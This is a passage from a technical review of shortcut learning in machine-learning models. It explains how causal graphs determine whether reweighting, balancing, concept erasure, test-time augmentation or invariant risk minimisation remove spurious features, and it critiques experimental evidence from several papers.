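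*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the match to a third criterion, *calibration*, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group (Y ⊥ Z | f(X)).

| How the data are distorted | Example | Criterion that matches counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Z affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
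| Selection depends on Z and the label | Illness and social status both affect who gets a lab test | Equalised odds |
| Selection depends on Z and the inputs | Finances and group membership both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

In the bank example, the open path is Z → S ← C → Y. Conditioning on the core content C blocks this path, so once a prediction uses all the information in C about repayment, group membership Z adds no further information.

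They also argue that fairness need not reduce accuracy if accuracy is measured on undistorted data. They prove this for both kinds of selection, provided that selection on the label doesn't change the label's overall frequency. To illustrate, they added a simulated protected group to a census dataset on income. Under selection on the label, the ordinary model was more accurate on the distorted data (87.7% against 86.1% for the fair model), but the fair model was more accurate on undistorted data (86.6% against 85.7%). These differences are small, and under selection on the inputs the two models were almost equally accurate.

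Researchers disagree about how closely the criteria match counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch call the two equivalent in these settings. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, uses a counterexample to reject a similar claim about demographic parity in general. Suppose an exam score follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and a predictor rates each person by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity.

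Someone rated +1 would, on average, have been rated ρ in the other group, where ρ is the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score the same person would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, the prediction stays at +1 and is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the rating would have averaged only +0.5. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so not even an experiment can reveal ρ.

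Anthis and Veitch avoid such cases by assuming faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. In Silva's example, the correction for the group mean cancels the effect of group membership on the score. Faithfulness is a fairly safe assumption about nature, but less so about a model trained with an independence penalty, because the model can lower the penalty through cancellation. It is safer to use the criteria only to detect unfair predictors, because an unfair predictor can also satisfy them.

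Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration when the groups differ in prevalence. Calibrating both groups to one common prevalence, as Kina and Petersen did for chest drains, also removes this conflict. This is sensible for a shortcut, because the difference in prevalence will not last.

Even where the match holds, someone has to decide which effects of Z to remove. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so unequal admission rates would refute counterfactual fairness. But women applying to Berkeley in 1973 had a lower overall admission rate largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The choice of department is a mediator between sex and admission, so full invariance removes its influence along with any direct discrimination. Path-specific versions of counterfactual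 fairness let an analyst keep some mediated effects and remove others. Developers face the same choice with mediators such as the chest drain.

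## Training a model not to use the shortcut

Developers can try to make a model satisfy the independence conditions by reweighting or rebalancing the training data, adding a penalty to the training loss, deleting information from the trained model, or editing its inputs. Whether each of these methods helps or does harm depends on the causal graph.

### Reweighting to an unconfounded distribution

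Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, start from a simple anti-causal graph:

Y → C → X ← Z, and Y ← U → Z

In the main example, Y is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and Z is whether the background is water or land. The label Y affects the image only through the core content C, which a good enough model could recover from the image. Only P(Z | Y) changes between training and deployment.

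The shift family then includes an *unconfounded distribution*, P°, in which each background is equally common for both kinds of bird. Under P°, the background contains no information about the label, so the best predictor uses only C. This predictor is risk-invariant in this family, so it is also the best risk-invariant predictor under P°.

Nobody has to collect data from P°. Developers can imitate it by giving each training case the weight

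u(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if Y and Z were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose Y and Z are both balanced and agree in 90% of cases. Each matching combination then makes up 45% of the data and each mismatched one 5%, but under P° each of the four would make up 25%. Matching cases therefore get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and mismatched cases get 0.25/0.05 = 5.

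The price is noise, because a tenth of the data now carries half the weight. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, which as a share of the data is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight:

1 / (0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5²) = 0.36

A thousand weighted images are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones, or about 40 at 99% agreement. If some combination never occurs, weighting can't make up for its absence.

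This calculation doesn't depend on why Y and Z correlate. It also works for a chest drain, which doctors insert because of pneumothorax, as long as only the treatment policy changes. It requires C and Z to be independent given Y, so it doesn't work for surgical ink.

### A penalty that fits the weights

With unlimited data, weighting would be enough. To reduce the noise, Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. Take the model's representations of images with Z = 0 and with Z = 1, and call their distributions P₀ and P₁. The MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function ω from a chosen set can find between them:

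MMD(P₀, P₁) = max over ω of ( E₀[ω] − E₁[ω] )

If the set is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In practice nobody searches through functions. A *kernel* scores the similarity of two representations, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones, and the squared MMD is

average similarity within Z = 0 + average similarity within Z = 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

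When the groups are thoroughly mixed, an image is as similar to the other group as to its own, and the terms cancel. Training minimises the weighted prediction loss plus α times the weighted squared MMD, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The weights are essential because without them, this marginal penalty would penalise even a perfect classifier on an anti-causal task. After weighting, Y is 1 in half the cases at either value of Z, so a perfect classifier incurs no penalty. Makar and colleagues prove that without the weights, a strict enough penalty excludes the best predictor.

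They also bound the remaining risk. If the MMD under P° is at most τ and the representation contains enough information to determine the label, then the expected loss under any distribution in the shift family exceeds the loss under P° by less than 2τ.

Because a model can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, α and the kernel's width are chosen in two steps. The first step computes the weighted MMD on five validation folds and discards every model whose average differs significantly from zero. The second selects the most accurate of the remaining models. A test on five folds is weak, so a model with a noisy MMD could pass without being invariant.

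On the bird photographs, with 90% agreement in training, the full method lost less AUROC than the alternatives as the test agreement moved away from 90%. Weighting the penalty made the largest difference. A model with a strict but unweighted penalty was fairly robust but fairly inaccurate, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as Z. The researchers removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test set, sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

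| Training method | AUROC, shifted | AUROC, not shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weights and weighted marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Unweighted marginal penalty | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The main comparison, 0.75 against 0.62, probably overstates the method's benefit. Ordinary training should do well without a distribution shift, but it scored 0.15 below the weighted model even then, so something other than the shortcut lowered its score. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.75 is better evidence for the penalty.

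The conditional penalty is theoretically sound for this graph, but it did worse than the weighted one. Makar and colleagues attribute this to small batches. Networks train on a few images at a time, and the conditional penalty has to compare the two values of Z separately within each label. In a batch of 16 where a tenth of the images are positive, it has only about two positive images to split between the values of Z. On the bird data, the conditional penalty was much less accurate than the weighted one at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every batch size. This result is therefore a reason to use larger batches and doesn't count against the graph.

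### When balancing works

Developers can also balance the data to get the same unconfounded distribution, by discarding cases from the common combinations of Y and Z, repeating cases from the rare ones, or resampling with the weights above. If Y and Z agree in 90% of cases, discarding cases until all four combinations are equally common keeps only 20% of the data. Balancing the labels alone is not enough, because Y and Z can still correlate afterward.

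Schrouff and colleagues tried joint balancing on four graphs. The causal-direction task used helpful reviews with artificial suffixes, and the other three used handwritten digits with coloured noise.

| Graph | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, purely spurious | Correlated | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Anti-causal, purely spurious | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
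| Causal-direction, confounded | Only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Causal-direction, confounded | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Anti-causal, with a second shortcut | Balanced for the first | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Anti-causal, with an entangled part | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

They prove that balancing gives the best risk-invariant predictor if two independences hold in the original data. With B for the background and E for the entangled part, these are

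C ⊥ Z | Y, and (B, E) ⊥ (Y, C) | Z

The core content may vary with Z only through the label, and the rest of the input must reflect only Z. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but they account for the table well. The purely spurious anti-causal task meets both, and balancing works there.

Balancing for colour leaves the second shortcut, the green cross, correlated with the label, which violates the second condition.

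In the entangled task, the noise had one colour if Y and Z were both 0 and another colour otherwise. Balancing makes all four combinations of Y and Z equally common, but colour still predicts the label Y. Every image with the first colour has Y = 0, and two-thirds of those with the second have Y = 1. A model that relies on colour gets every case with Y = 0 and Z = 1 wrong, which is consistent with the worst-group accuracy of zero. Adding a conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially, because colour varies with Z among cases with Y = 0.

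The causal-direction task violates the first condition because Y is a collider between C and Z. In the earlier example, C and U are fair coins, Z equals U, and Y is 1 with probability 90%, 50% or 10% when two, one or none of the coins are 1. If C = 1, the share of cases with Y = 1 is 90% when Z = 1 and 50% when Z = 0. Balancing only narrows these to 79% and 70%, so the best predictor on the balanced data still uses Z. Makar and colleagues suggest that their results extend to other graphs whenever the association is purely spurious. That is true for selection, but this example shows that it can fail for confounding.

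Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing reduces accuracy in the causal-direction task, citing the fall from 65.8% to 57.4%. But much of the 65.8% came from the suffixes, and where the correlation was absent, the balanced model was slightly more accurate. A better comparison is between models trained with the marginal penalty. At similar penalty strengths, those trained on the original data were more accurate across the test sets than those trained on balanced data.

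Balancing also interferes with a later marginal penalty here, because it makes C and Z correlate, as in the earlier coin example. On the balanced reviews, a medium penalty made accuracy vary more across test sets. Weighting should therefore be combined with a marginal penalty in an anti-causal task, as in the chest X-ray experiment, but not in a confounded causal-direction task. In an anti-causal task, a conditional penalty works with or without balancing.

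It can be harder to tell whether real data meet the conditions for balancing. For predicting blond hair in the celebrity photographs, balancing by perceived gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, and starting from a pretrained network raised it to 73%. Average accuracy was 84% and 87% respectively, so a substantial gap remained. Balancing evidently helped a lot even though at least one of its conditions seems to fail.

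### Erasing the feature from a representation

Developers who cannot retrain the model and have only its representations can use *concept erasure*, which edits the representations to remove Z. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from predicting Z better than a constant guess. The edit makes the average representation the same for both values of Z.

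The edit does not change linear scores that are uncorrelated with Z. In a confounded causal-direction task, C and Z are independent, so scores based on C are preserved. In an anti-causal task, C correlates with Z through the label, so the edit also removes part of the label's signal.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out the cost. Let d be the gap in average score between positive and negative cases with the same Z, and let β be P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0). If d is the same for both values of Z, equal averages require

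m₁ − m₀ = −βd

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of negative cases with Z = 1 and Z = 0. At 90% agreement, β is 0.8. Call waterbirds positive and water Z = 1. After erasure, waterbirds on water score only 0.2d above landbirds on land, while waterbirds on land score 1.8d above landbirds on water. The first comparison accounts for 81% of all pairs of a waterbird and a landbird. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and ranked 90% of pairs correctly before erasure, He and colleagues' formula gives an AUROC of 0.66 afterward.

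An alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between Z = 0 and Z = 1 within each value of the label Y. It is the linear counterpart of f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, so it suits anti-causal tasks. It requires labels for Y and Z during fitting, but not when applied to new cases.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where 88% of patients with a chest drain had pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They wanted to share representations for diagnosis without disclosing who had been treated.

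| Representation | AUROC for pneumothorax, linear classifier | Same, only patients without drains | AUROC for detecting drains among patients with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.767 |

Erasing within labels reduced the AUROC loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and hid the drains about equally well. But the middle column matters most for a model that screens untreated patients, and the original representation is best there. A drain can't distort the ranking of patients who have none, although it could still distort their probabilities and make any fixed threshold misleading. The experiment is good evidence that TC-LEACE does less damage than LEACE, but it provides no evidence that either method improves screening.

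The last column also shows that plenty of information about drains survived. Both methods prevent only linear classifiers from detecting the drains, and a small neural network could still do so. Such a network's accuracy on pneumothorax also fell only slightly after LEACE, from 0.918 to 0.897. A nonlinear classifier trained on an erased representation may therefore still use the shortcut.

In a larger test on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE mainly helped when the two attributes were strongly correlated. For the third of the pairs with the weakest correlations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions from the representation instead of one.

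*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that removes all covariance with Z while leaving the covariance with Y unchanged. However, the paper proves that if developers retrain a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), every method that removes the same direction gives the same predictions, because retraining undoes the difference between them. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLICE and LEACE.

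SPLICE can help when developers use regularisation or leave the last layer unchanged. Holsteg and colleagues left it unchanged in Llama language models, which had to continue sentences about people in various professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as waitresses being women. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 4.0, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 19. After LEACE, these factors were 0.9 and 7.7, and after SPLICE they were 0.8 and 13.4. SPLICE therefore kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in this model, but it raised the factual factor well above its original value in two Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour.

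If Z is known for every case, a simpler edit is to subtract the average difference between the groups. *LEACE* includes a version of this and shows that it changes the representation even less. In an anti-causal task, however, the subtraction can make Z easier to detect among cases with the same label. Suppose a score is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, whatever the background. At 90% agreement, the average is 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land, so the edit lowers every score on water by 0.8 relative to those on land. Waterbirds that had the same score now have different scores depending on their background. He and colleagues observed this effect on the X-rays, where a similar subtraction made drains easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same label.

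Erasing nonlinear traces does not avoid the conflict. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the information worth keeping is entangled with the concept. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found that existing methods either left much of the concept in place or destroyed all the useful information. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) limits the damage by keeping each edit within the region that representations of natural inputs occupy. This helps to spare correlated concepts, but how much of the correlation belongs to the label still depends on the causal graph, as it did with the erasure of negation described earlier.

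### Several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after earlier work that documented it. The paper also notes that corrections based on edited inputs usually cover only some of the shortcuts in real data. The green cross in the digits experiment is a small example.

Treating every recorded variable as a shortcut makes the weights extreme, because even twelve yes-or-no variables have 4,096 combinations, many of which will be rare or absent. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) shows that it is enough to reweight for the variables that directly affect the input. In detecting eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, camera quality is such a variable, but a patient's sugar intake is not, because it affects the retina only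 through the disease.

To find the relevant variables, they apply two tests to each candidate Zᵢ:

1. If Y is independent of Zᵢ given the other candidates, drop Zᵢ, because it adds no information about the label.
2. Keep Zᵢ only if the image depends on it given Y and the other candidates.

The second test is unreliable on raw images because they contain so many pixel values. Zheng and Makar therefore train a model to predict all the candidates from the image, and test its predictions instead of the pixels. In a bird experiment with 12 candidates, only the background and some artificial camera marks affected the image. The method identified exactly those two in all 10 runs. Testing the raw images succeeded in only one run and missed one of the two shortcuts in the other nine.

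They also need weights for variables that may be continuous or have many values. *Permutation weighting* gets these by training a classifier to tell the original data from a copy whose labels have been shuffled, so that Y no longer correlates with anything. Each case's weight is the odds that it came from the shuffled copy. In the 90% example, a mismatched case is five times as common in the shuffled copy as in the original, which again gives a weight of 5. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses these weights for models that make predictions from human-readable concepts. Zheng and Makar penalise the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* instead of the MMD. This is a kernel measure of dependence that can handle several variables of any type.

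On the bird images, the full method had the highest AUROC when the researchers reversed both correlations. On the retinal photographs, where the shortcut was a set of black patches, it scored 0.72 under reversal, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weights alone. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the reported uncertainty was 0.026, although Zheng and Makar call it a vast improvement.

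The method can only select from recorded variables. It also assumes that the task is anti-causal and that the image causes none of the candidate variables.

### Averaging over edited inputs

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's input rather than the model. Another model writes a version of each text for every value of Z, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions for these versions. Since the versions are the same whatever the original value of Z, the final prediction is invariant to Z, provided the weights are too.

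They assume the same anti-causal graph as Makar and colleagues, along with a perfect editor and a model that reports the true training probabilities. Let f*(x) be the probability of Y = 1 given only the core content, and x_z the text edited to have Z = z. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of the prediction for x_z = log-odds of f*(x) + λ(z)

λ(z) = log [ P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0) ]

The shortcut shifts every prediction's log-odds by an amount that depends only on z. Suppose the core content gives odds of 4 to 1, so the right answer is 80%, and Z agrees with the label in 90% of training cases. The two edits multiply the odds by 9 and by 1/9, which gives predictions of 97% and 31%. Their plain average is 64%, which is too close to 50%. But because each shift is constant, averaging with fixed weights never changes the order of the cases. Matton and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction has the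 same AUROC as the best invariant predictor.

The probabilities are also correct if each edit's weight is P(z | C), the frequency of that value of Z among training examples with the same core content. Here the weights are 0.74 and 0.26, and the average is exactly 80%. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights would also give 80%, but only because the two shifts happen to cancel.

Computing P(z | C) directly requires the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. The estimate also assumes that the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and that the edits do not differ in length or fluency in ways that affect those probabilities. Their full procedure, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled texts and reverts to equal weights if the shortcut is weak, if one value of Z gets nearly all the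 weight, or if the weights do not rise and fall with the model's predictions as the theory implies they should.

They tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, with a sentence inserted that gave the user's opinion. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. They trained the models on data in which the shortcut correlated strongly with the correct answer, then reversed the correlation in the test data.

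| Method (AUROC) | Mathematics, trained on whole texts | Biographies, trained on whole texts | Mathematics, trained on labels only | Biographies, trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

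Estimated weights did better when training had covered the whole text than when it had covered only the labels, which makes sense because training on labels alone doesn't teach a model how common each text is. Without any fine-tuning, Matton and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 0.61 on the mathematics task and from 0.76 to 0.79 on biographies.

These gains are impressive for a method that needs no training, but the researchers inserted the opinions themselves, so the graph was correct by construction. A real user's opinion may depend on the solution, since a competent user would approve of good work more often. This adds an arrow C → Z and makes the opinion partly valid evidence, like a doctor's ink. Editing images is also harder than replacing a sentence.

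The idea also works for confounded causal-direction tasks, where the weights are even simpler. C and Z are independent, so P(z | C) is just P(z). In the coin example, if C = 1, the predictions for the two values of Z are 90% and 50%. The two values are equally common, so the average is 70%, which is the right probability given C alone.

### Which method suits which graph

| Graph | Suitable methods | What to avoid |
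|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, purely spurious (bird and background) | Balancing, or weights with a weighted marginal penalty; conditional penalty with large batches; erasure within each label; averaging over edits | Unweighted marginal penalty; erasing all linear trace of Z |
| Anti-causal, with an unstable mediator (chest drain) | The same, if only P(Z given Y) changes | The same |
| Anti-causal, with an entangled part | Conditional penalty, with or without balancing, if the entangled signal is not worth keeping | Balancing alone |
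| Anti-causal, with several shortcuts | Selecting the relevant variables, then weights and a penalty for all of them | Correcting only one |
| Causal-direction, confounded, purely spurious (helpful votes with artificial suffixes) | Marginal penalty on the original data; linear erasure of Z; averaging over edits weighted by P(z) | Balancing, especially before a marginal penalty; conditional penalty |
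| Causal-direction, selection only, purely spurious | Balancing; conditional penalty; erasure within each label | Unweighted marginal penalty |
| Core content also affects Z (surgical ink) | A penalty within levels of whatever determined Z, such as a recorded suspicion score | Any method that conditions on or balances by the label alone |

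## Checking the graph and the correction

Every verdict so far depends on a causal graph that someone drew. Testing the graph against data can reveal errors but can't prove it correct, because other graphs may fit the data equally well. A corrected model needs its own test, because the correction may have failed to remove the shortcut or may have removed valid signal too.

### Independences to test

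If a graph blocks every path between two recorded variables, those variables should be independent in the data. When Z is recorded, most of the graphs discussed earlier make at least one such prediction:

| Graph | Example | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Y ← U → Z, with U recorded | Pneumonia, hospital department and X-ray style | Y ⊥ Z given U |
| A → Y → Z | Smoking, lung cancer and weight loss | A ⊥ Z given Y |
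| Y ← U → A → Z, with A recorded | Melanoma, a doctor's suspicion score and ink | Y ⊥ Z given A |
| C ← Y ← U → Z | Type of bird and background | C ⊥ Z given Y |
| C → Y ← U → Z | Helpful votes and sentiment | C ⊥ Z, but not given Y |

The last two rows involve the core content C, which is inside the image or text. Testing them requires a separate measurement of C, such as a person's estimate of the bird's bill length. The model's score is a poor substitute because, if it varies with Z, the problem may be in the model rather than the graph.

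We can check the ink graph by grouping the lesions by suspicion score and comparing the melanoma rates of marked and unmarked lesions within each group. We then shuffle the marks among lesions with the same score, recompute the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the marks contain information that the score lacks. For example, the doctors may have felt the lesions, in which case the graph needs another path.

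A test can also fail when the graph is right. If clerks sometimes record the wrong department, X-ray style will still predict pneumonia within each recorded department. Even with a correct graph and accurate records, someone who runs twenty tests at the 5% level should expect about one to fail by chance. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real dependence.

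### Different graphs, same prediction

Suppose a model predicts depression (Y) from poor sleep (Z), and the data also record daytime tiredness (T). Among people who sleep equally well, tiredness and depression turn out to be unrelated. At least three graphs predict this:

- T ← Z → Y: poor sleep causes both;
- T → Z → Y: tiredness disrupts sleep, which causes depression;
- Y → Z → T: depression disrupts sleep, which causes tiredness.

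Only the collider, T → Z ← Y, implies a different pattern, in which tiredness and depression are unrelated overall but related among people who sleep equally well. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) explains that the typical approach to causal discovery is to estimate this class and then work out which causal effects the data can identify or bound.

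Differences within a class can matter a lot for a suspect feature. In a hypothetical population, half the people sleep badly, and 40% of the poor sleepers and 10% of the others are depressed. The model is then used in a noisy city where more people sleep badly, so D points at Z. If poor sleep causes depression, 40% of poor sleepers there will still be depressed, and sleep is a valid predictor.

Now suppose depression causes poor sleep. In the original population, 80% of depressed people and 40% of the others slept badly. If noise in the new city raises these figures to 90% and 80%, only 27% of poor sleepers there are depressed, which makes sleep a shortcut. We can't tell which of these two graphs is right from data on the original population, however much we collect. Domain knowledge might help, for example if patients' histories show which problem started first, or if a trial found that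 treating insomnia prevents depression.

### What several environments add

Data from the noisy city would also help. If 40% of poor sleepers there are depressed, as before, that supports the graph in which sleep is a cause. *Invariant causal prediction*, the method that Peters and colleagues propose, applies this reasoning to every combination of features:

1. For each subset of the features, regress Y on that subset in every environment.
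2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the leftover errors differ significantly between environments.
3. Report only the features that appear in every subset that survived.

The method does not require knowing which mechanisms changed, as long as the label's own mechanism did not. If the tests use the 5% level, the true set of causes then passes them with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, any feature that appears in every passing subset must be a true cause, so the answer contains no false causes.

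For example, suppose Y = C + noise and Z = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. C has variance 1 at the first site and 4 at the second.

| Features | First site | Second site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Rejected |
| C | Slope 1, leftover variance 1 | The same | Survives |
| Z | Slope 0.67, leftover variance 0.67 | Slope 0.83, leftover variance 0.83 | Rejected |
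| C and Z | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, leftover variance 0.5 | The same | Survives |

The method reports C, which is the only cause. But the last row is also stable and has half the leftover variance, so a developer who used only the reported features would discard a valid predictor. The list of surviving subsets is more useful than the final answer for deciding whether Z is a shortcut. A third site where Z was noisier would change the slopes in the last row and eliminate that row.

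The method often reports few causes or none. With a single environment, the empty subset is never rejected, so the method reports no causes. It also reports none in tasks where every feature is an effect of the label. Hidden common causes can invalidate the guarantee, as can dividing the data into environments by something the label affects, such as the ward a patient went to after diagnosis. The number of subsets also grows quickly, and 20 features give more than a million.

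Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, add two objections. The method rejects even the true causes if the amount of noise in Y differs between environments, and it needs meaningful variables, which pixels are not. Their alternative learns a representation from the raw input such that a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In practice, training minimises

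Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ(f) is the error of predictor f in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the penalty, is positive if multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error, which means the predictor is not the best one for that environment.

In the example, the best multiple of Z is 0.67 at one site and 0.83 at the other, so the only prediction based on Z alone that avoids the penalty is always zero. Predicting C avoids it, and so does predicting 0.5C + 0.5Z, which has a lower error. Invariant risk minimisation therefore keeps Z, which is the right decision if the deployment sites also differ only in C.

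Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task to test this. The shape of a handwritten digit indicated the right label 75% of the time. Its colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only evidence in training that colour is less reliable than shape.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others do not. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the unstable features. Ten hospitals would therefore not be enough if the unstable features of an X-ray had ten or more dimensions.

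The nonlinear result is more worrying. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the stable predictor in training, yet behave like an ordinary model once the environment is different enough. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The same problem affects several later variants. Training may not always find such a predictor, but a low penalty doesn't prove that the model is safe.

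*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that the output of causal discovery is hard to check on the data at hand. Analysts can partly address this by leaving one site out of the analysis and testing the result there.

### Editing the feature and relabelling

Another way to test an arrow from Z to Y is to change Z and ask people for the label again. Researchers edit only the suspect feature in a few hundred texts and have someone confirm that the rest of the meaning is intact. Other people then label the original and edited versions without knowing which is which, and the researchers compare those labels with the model's predictions.

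| After the edit, people's label | After the edit, the model's prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Changes | The model uses Z, but Z does not affect the label |
| Changes | Changes in the same way | Z affects the label, and the model responds correctly |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model ignores valid signal, perhaps because of an overcorrection |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No sign that the model relies on Z |

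People don't always give the same text the same label, so some of them should also label unedited texts twice. If 8% of labels change when nothing has been edited, a 10% change after an edit is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

Relabelling works only if people determine the label by looking at the input, as they do for sentiment. It doesn't work when the label is a biopsy result, because nobody can determine that result by looking at an edited photograph. The first row of the table doesn't prove that Z is a shortcut, because a feature such as ink can be a valid predictor without affecting the label.

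Veitch and colleagues mention that developers can also train on edited pairs, which enforces invariance directly. They warn that realistic edits are hard to make for many language tasks and that models may not generalise from them.

### What attribution and concept tools can show

*Attribution methods* score how important each part of an input is to a prediction, often displaying the scores as a heat map. Even a perfect map would show only that the model uses a feature, not whether the feature's relation to the label will last.

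*Feature salience*, from February 2026, tested whether the maps show even that much. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it didn't appear at all. They ran five attribution methods on test images with and without the watermark.

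The watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance, even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while in a comparison of the first two versions of the data, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that higher numbers meant darker pixels, three of the five methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more in networks trained on watermarked images.

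The study used one type of network and default settings, so other combinations may do better. But its results are a serious problem for anyone using a heat map as proof of a shortcut. *Feature salience* also notes that a model may use an uninformative feature for a good reason. For example, a network has to recognise a watermark to discount the brightness it adds to the animal underneath, so "correcting" that behaviour could make predictions worse.

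Concept-ranking tools look inside the model for human-readable ideas. In a second study from February 2026, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Their method has four steps:

1. A separate vision-language model scores each image for tens of thousands of words.
2. A regression finds the direction in the tested model's internal activations that corresponds to each word.
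3. The researchers calculate how a small movement in that direction would affect the probability of an answer such as "malignant".
4. They repeat the calculation on resampled images and keep only the words with a statistically significant effect.

The method was tested on simple shapes, using models trained on a correlation that was reversed in the test images. It identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a baseline that only correlated features with the model's outputs. In an earlier test without the reversal, the method failed for two of the eight pairs of features, both involving position in the image.

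For one model, the words "tattoo" and "purpura" ranked highly on photographs of skin, and the images that activated them most showed blue or purple surgical ink. The researchers then drew ink on generated images of plain skin. The ink raised the model's probability of "malignant" for both lighter and darker skin, but only for darker skin when the prompt included example cases. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore depend on the prompt, so developers should test the prompt they plan to deploy.

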